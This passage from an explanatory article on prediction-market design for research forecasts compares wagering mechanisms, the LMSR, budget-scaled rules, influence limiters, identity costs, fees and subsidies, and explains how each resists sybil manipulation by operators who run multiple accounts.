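Weighted-score wagering has no sponsor's subsidy, so all winnings come from other traders. This is a serious drawback for a research market. If one agent has run a pilot study and nobody else bets, the average score is the agent's own score and the agent earns nothing, whereas the LMSR would pay it up to 69.3 credits. Twenty copies of one language model that all make the same forecast would also earn nothing under weighted-score wagering.

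An older theoretical objection, from Milgrom and Stokey, is that fully rational traders who start from the same assumptions shouldn't bet against each other without a subsidy. Lambert and colleagues reply that people do bet in such markets, because they disagree from the start or are overconfident.

Traders also have less to gain or lose than their stakes suggest. No trader can earn more than 100% of its stake, and anyone who forecasts something other than 0 or 1 always gets part of it back. In the example, the operator lost only slightly more than a quarter of its 40 credits, even though its forecast was badly wrong. Tossing a coin to decide whether to replace the score with an all-or-nothing one raises the stakes and keeps the system sybilproof.

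The funder also loses the running price, because traders bet only once and there is no forecast until betting closes. This rules out the two-account bluff described earlier, in which one account misleads other traders and a second profits from their mistake. Lambert and colleagues leave open whether a version with trading over time could still reward honesty.

Chen, Devanur and colleagues (2014) point out in *Removing Arbitrage from Wagering Mechanisms* that a trader with no information can sometimes make a guaranteed profit when other traders disagree. If one trader stakes 50 credits on 0.20 and another stakes 50 on 0.80, a third who stakes 100 on 0.50 earns 4.5 credits whatever the result. The third trader needs only a good guess at what the others will say. Chen and colleagues propose variants of the wagering mechanism that remain sybilproof and let the organiser keep this money.

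*A Market for Trading Forecasts* (Raja, Pinson and colleagues, 2022) brings back a paying sponsor. A client posts a question with its own forecast and offers a price for each unit of improvement on that forecast. The platform combines the traders' forecasts, weighted by stake, and gives the client the result before the event. Traders then receive a share of the client's payment as well as their winnings from each other. This solves the problem of the lone informed agent, but it still gives the most weight to whoever stakes the most.

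Wagering does have an advantage for the doctoral student who fears betting against a supervisor. Cummings and colleagues add random noise to the average that each score has to beat, so that traders can't easily work out someone else's forecast from their own profits. At the setting they suggest might be acceptable, expected profits shrink to about 63% of their usual size, and the system breaks even only on average. They found no comparable fix for automated market makers such as the LMSR. Keeping the sponsor's loss bounded requires the privacy guarantee to weaken so quickly with each trade that they consider such markets impractical.

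### Scaling bets to budgets

Fortnow and Sami offer a rule that keeps the subsidy and the running price. They designed it mainly for questions with three or more outcomes, where a trader with little money might not move the prices directly towards its own opinion, but it also works for yes/no questions.

A trader deposits a budget and reports a forecast. Let B be the most that anyone could lose on any allowed move. A trader who deposits B or more moves the price all the way to its forecast and receives the full change in score. A trader who deposits less, say a fifth of B, moves the price a fifth of the way and receives a fifth of that change.

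Suppose the score is 100 times the one above, so that B is 100 credits. The price is 0.50, and an operator who believes 0.80 deposits 20 credits, which raises the price to 0.56. The operator gains 4.2 credits if the finding replicates and loses 7.8 if it doesn't, for an expected profit of 1.80. If the operator splits the 20 credits evenly between two accounts, the first raises the price to 0.53 and the second to 0.557, and their combined expected profit is 1.63. The second account earns less because the market rewards it only for improving on the price the first one left.

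Fortnow and Sami prove that splitting a budget never increases profit under the scaled rule if the accounts report one after another, so the rule is myopically sybilproof, like the LMSR. The proof depends on the rule moving the price only part of the way to each trader's forecast. If the market instead scored each trader against the previous trader's full forecast, the operator could deposit 1 credit in one account to report 0, then use the other 19 to "correct" this to 0.80. Its expected profit would rise to 11.6 credits.

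The theorem covers only consecutive reports because the operator's accounts then make every price change between its first report and its last. If one account profits from a price that another set badly, the other account has already paid for that profit. If an honest trader reports in between, that trader may pay for part of the change, which makes the two-account bluff possible again. Fortnow and Sami think the restriction is unavoidable, since such bluffs can be profitable even when traders have unlimited budgets.

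The scaled rule also makes large round trips costly. If the operator in the example pays another 20-credit deposit to bring the price back from 0.56 to 0.50, it loses 2.88 credits whatever the outcome. But the loss grows with the square of the gap between the reported forecast and the current price. An operator whose forecasts are only a point or so from the current price loses about 0.003 credits per round trip, so it can still make a large number of trades, and an operator that deposits the full 100 credits each time loses nothing.

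The protection reduces what honest traders with small budgets can expect to earn. Under the ordinary version of the same scoring rule, a trader with 20 credits could raise the price from 0.50 to 0.67 and expect to earn 7.3 credits, about four times as much as with the protection. Fortnow and Sami argue that later traders may benefit, because anyone who knows the size of the deposit can work out what the trader believed. But a market with two trades per person may have few later traders.

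### Making accounts earn their influence

Fortnow and Sami adapted their formula from the influence limiter, a defence for recommender systems, which suggest films or products based on other people's ratings. Resnick and Sami summarise this defence in *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits*. The limiter uses an account's past accuracy in place of a deposit.

The system records how much each account's rating changed the prediction. When the true answer arrives, the system credits the account if the change reduced the error and debits it if the change increased the error. On the next item, it limits the account's influence so that the account can do no more damage than its accumulated credit plus a small starting allowance of c/n. The designer chooses n, the number of fake accounts to guard against, and c, the total damage to tolerate. No account can do more than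 c/n of net damage, so n accounts can do at most c.

For research forecasts, damage could mean the increase in squared error. With c = 0.05 and n = 1,000, a thousand new accounts working together could raise a price of 0.50 by less than 5 percentage points. If an operator has one account worsen the forecast so that another gets credit for repairing it, the first can worsen it only by its own small allowance.

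The limit applies to the total over all questions, so it doesn't protect any particular one. An operator that pushes a price from 0.50 to 0.80 adds 0.39 to the squared error if the finding fails. It could earn the right to do so by first reducing the error by 0.05 on each of eight other questions. The funder would then have better forecasts on those eight questions and a false price on the one the operator cared about. Resnick and Sami chose to limit net damage because a fixed limit on every item would waste more information from honest raters.

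Even so, the influence limiter discards some of what honest newcomers know. Resnick and Sami measure this loss in information-theoretic terms and show that, for each honest rater, it is at most proportional to log(n/c). They also prove that no system with the same protection can do fundamentally better. Guarding against a million accounts instead of a thousand raises this bound by only about 70% when c = 0.05. But a system that guards against an unlimited number of accounts has to discard everything, so a platform still needs a limit on how many accounts one operator can open.

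The delay before questions settle is a bigger problem for a research market. If thirty replication questions all trade before any result arrives, no account can build a record. With the settings above, 65 honest newcomers together could move a price of 0.50 by only about a third of a percentage point. The sponsor could start with questions that settle within days, but success on those may be a poor guide to how well an agent judges replications.

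*Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* (Christiano, 2014) addresses a related problem, in which users must repeatedly decide whether to deal with one another. Its protocol limits the damage each malicious user can do, and each user's worst-case loss doesn't depend on the number of users. Because the limit applies to each malicious user, an operator with more accounts could still do more total damage.

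### When each account has a price

All these guarantees hold even if accounts are free to open. Mazorra Roig and Della Penna (2023), in *The Cost of Sybils, Credible Commitments, and False-Name Proof Mechanisms*, study what happens when each identity costs money. In their example, a reward of 10 is split equally among all identities, and each identity costs 0.1. If others hold three identities, a participant nets 2.4 with one identity and 3.8 with two. The most profitable number is 14, which nets 6.8. An identity would have to cost at least 1.5, fifteen times as much, to make a second one unprofitable.

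The outcome is worse if everyone does the same calculation. With four participants, each buys about 19 identities, and together they spend about 7.5 of the reward of 10. Each still receives a quarter of the reward, as they would if nobody had cheated, but has also paid for the fakes. In general, n participants together keep only about 1/n of the reward after these purchases. A price that is too low therefore harms honest traders, who have to pay it and then buy fake accounts to keep up.

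A sponsor can make extra identities worthless, without charging for them, by reducing the reward as more identities join. Mazorra Roig and Della Penna find that the most generous rule of this kind pays each of n identities R/2^(n−1), where R is the full reward. If the full reward is 10, four identities would receive 1.25 each, or 5 in total, while twenty would receive less than 0.0004 in total. Equal participation bonuses are therefore a poor way to attract AI agents to an open market.

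Dividing the reward in proportion to stakes is sybilproof and pays out all of it, but it favours the richest participants. Participants may also borrow to increase their stakes, so the largest share can go to whoever has the best credit.

### Fees in a thin market

A sponsor that wants to keep the LMSR can prevent some attacks with simpler rules. The most obvious is to offer no reward for trading, or to make the fee on each trade larger than the reward. With a 1% fee, the 27,700 shares of fake volume in the earlier example would cost 183 credits instead of nothing, though an operator might still pay that to bring a question to a funder's attention. The fee does little to deter fake agreement, since it adds only 0.9 credits to the 22.3 that an operator expects to lose by holding a false price of 0.80.

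The fee also discourages honest traders whose opinions are close to the current price. For b = 100, the table shows the expected profit of a trader who finds the anagram price at 0.50, buys the best number of yes shares and holds them until the market settles.

| Trader's estimate | No fee | 1% fee | 3% fee | 10% fee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
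| 0.70 | 8.2 | 7.7 | 6.8 | 4.1 |

A 3% fee takes more than half the profit from the smallest correction but only about a sixth from the largest. The fee depends on how much the trader spends, while the profit depends on how far the price is from the trader's estimate. Small price errors are therefore the first to go uncorrected.

Fees harm thin markets more because all these profits shrink as b falls. Suppose reading a paper costs an agent 0.15 credits of computing time and will move its estimate from 0.50 to either 0.60 or 0.40. At b = 10, the agent can expect to earn 0.20 credits from trading without a fee, 0.18 with a 1% fee and 0.14 with a 3% fee. It would not read the paper under the 3% fee, because it would earn less than the reading costs. At b = 100, it would earn 1.4 credits after the 3% fee and would read the paper.

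A platform could reduce the harm by charging only traders who sell before the market settles. A single account would pay for its round trips, while an honest trader who bought and held would pay nothing. Honest traders who changed their minds would still pay, and an operator could avoid the charge by buying equal numbers of yes and no shares in separate accounts, if it was willing to tie up the money until settlement.

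### Rewards, free credit and question subsidies

A platform can reward participation by counting only positions that traders hold until resolution. A round trip leaves no position, so it earns nothing. A reward for each share held, or a bonus on profits, would still pay an operator who holds matching yes and no shares in two accounts. If one account wins 100 credits and the other loses 100, a 5% bonus on the winner's profit gives the operator 5 credits without risk.

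The platform can remove that gain by also charging losers 5%. Every profit and loss in the market is then 5% larger, just as if the sponsor had raised b by 5% and prices had moved in the same way. A sponsor with money for participation bonuses can therefore spend it on a higher b, which rewards good forecasts and makes the price more expensive to push. However, honest traders may have to wait months for a replication result before they are paid.

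The safest rule for free credit is that traders can never withdraw it or anything they win with it, and that it doesn't count towards prizes. A trader can still transfer credit between two accounts, but the winning account gains only play money. The rule shuts out able newcomers without money of their own, such as students, unless the sponsor recruits and funds them individually.

It also doesn't prevent fake agreement. Four accounts with 100 free credits each could push the anagram price from 0.50 to 0.99 without risking any real money. The platform would have to keep free credit in a separate practice market, and funders would have to ignore the prices there.

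Finally, a sponsor can limit its subsidy to questions it has chosen, and set the opening price and resolution terms itself. An agent then cannot collect the subsidy by asking about a result it already has, or by resolving its own question in its favour. It can still profit if it knows the answer to one of the sponsor's questions, but the sponsor wanted that answer. The rule does not prevent fake volume or fake agreement, and it gives the sponsor more work. It may also leave out good questions that only a specialist would think to ask. The sponsor can let traders open markets on those questions with their own money, and later consider subsidising them from an opening price that reflects what traders have already revealed.
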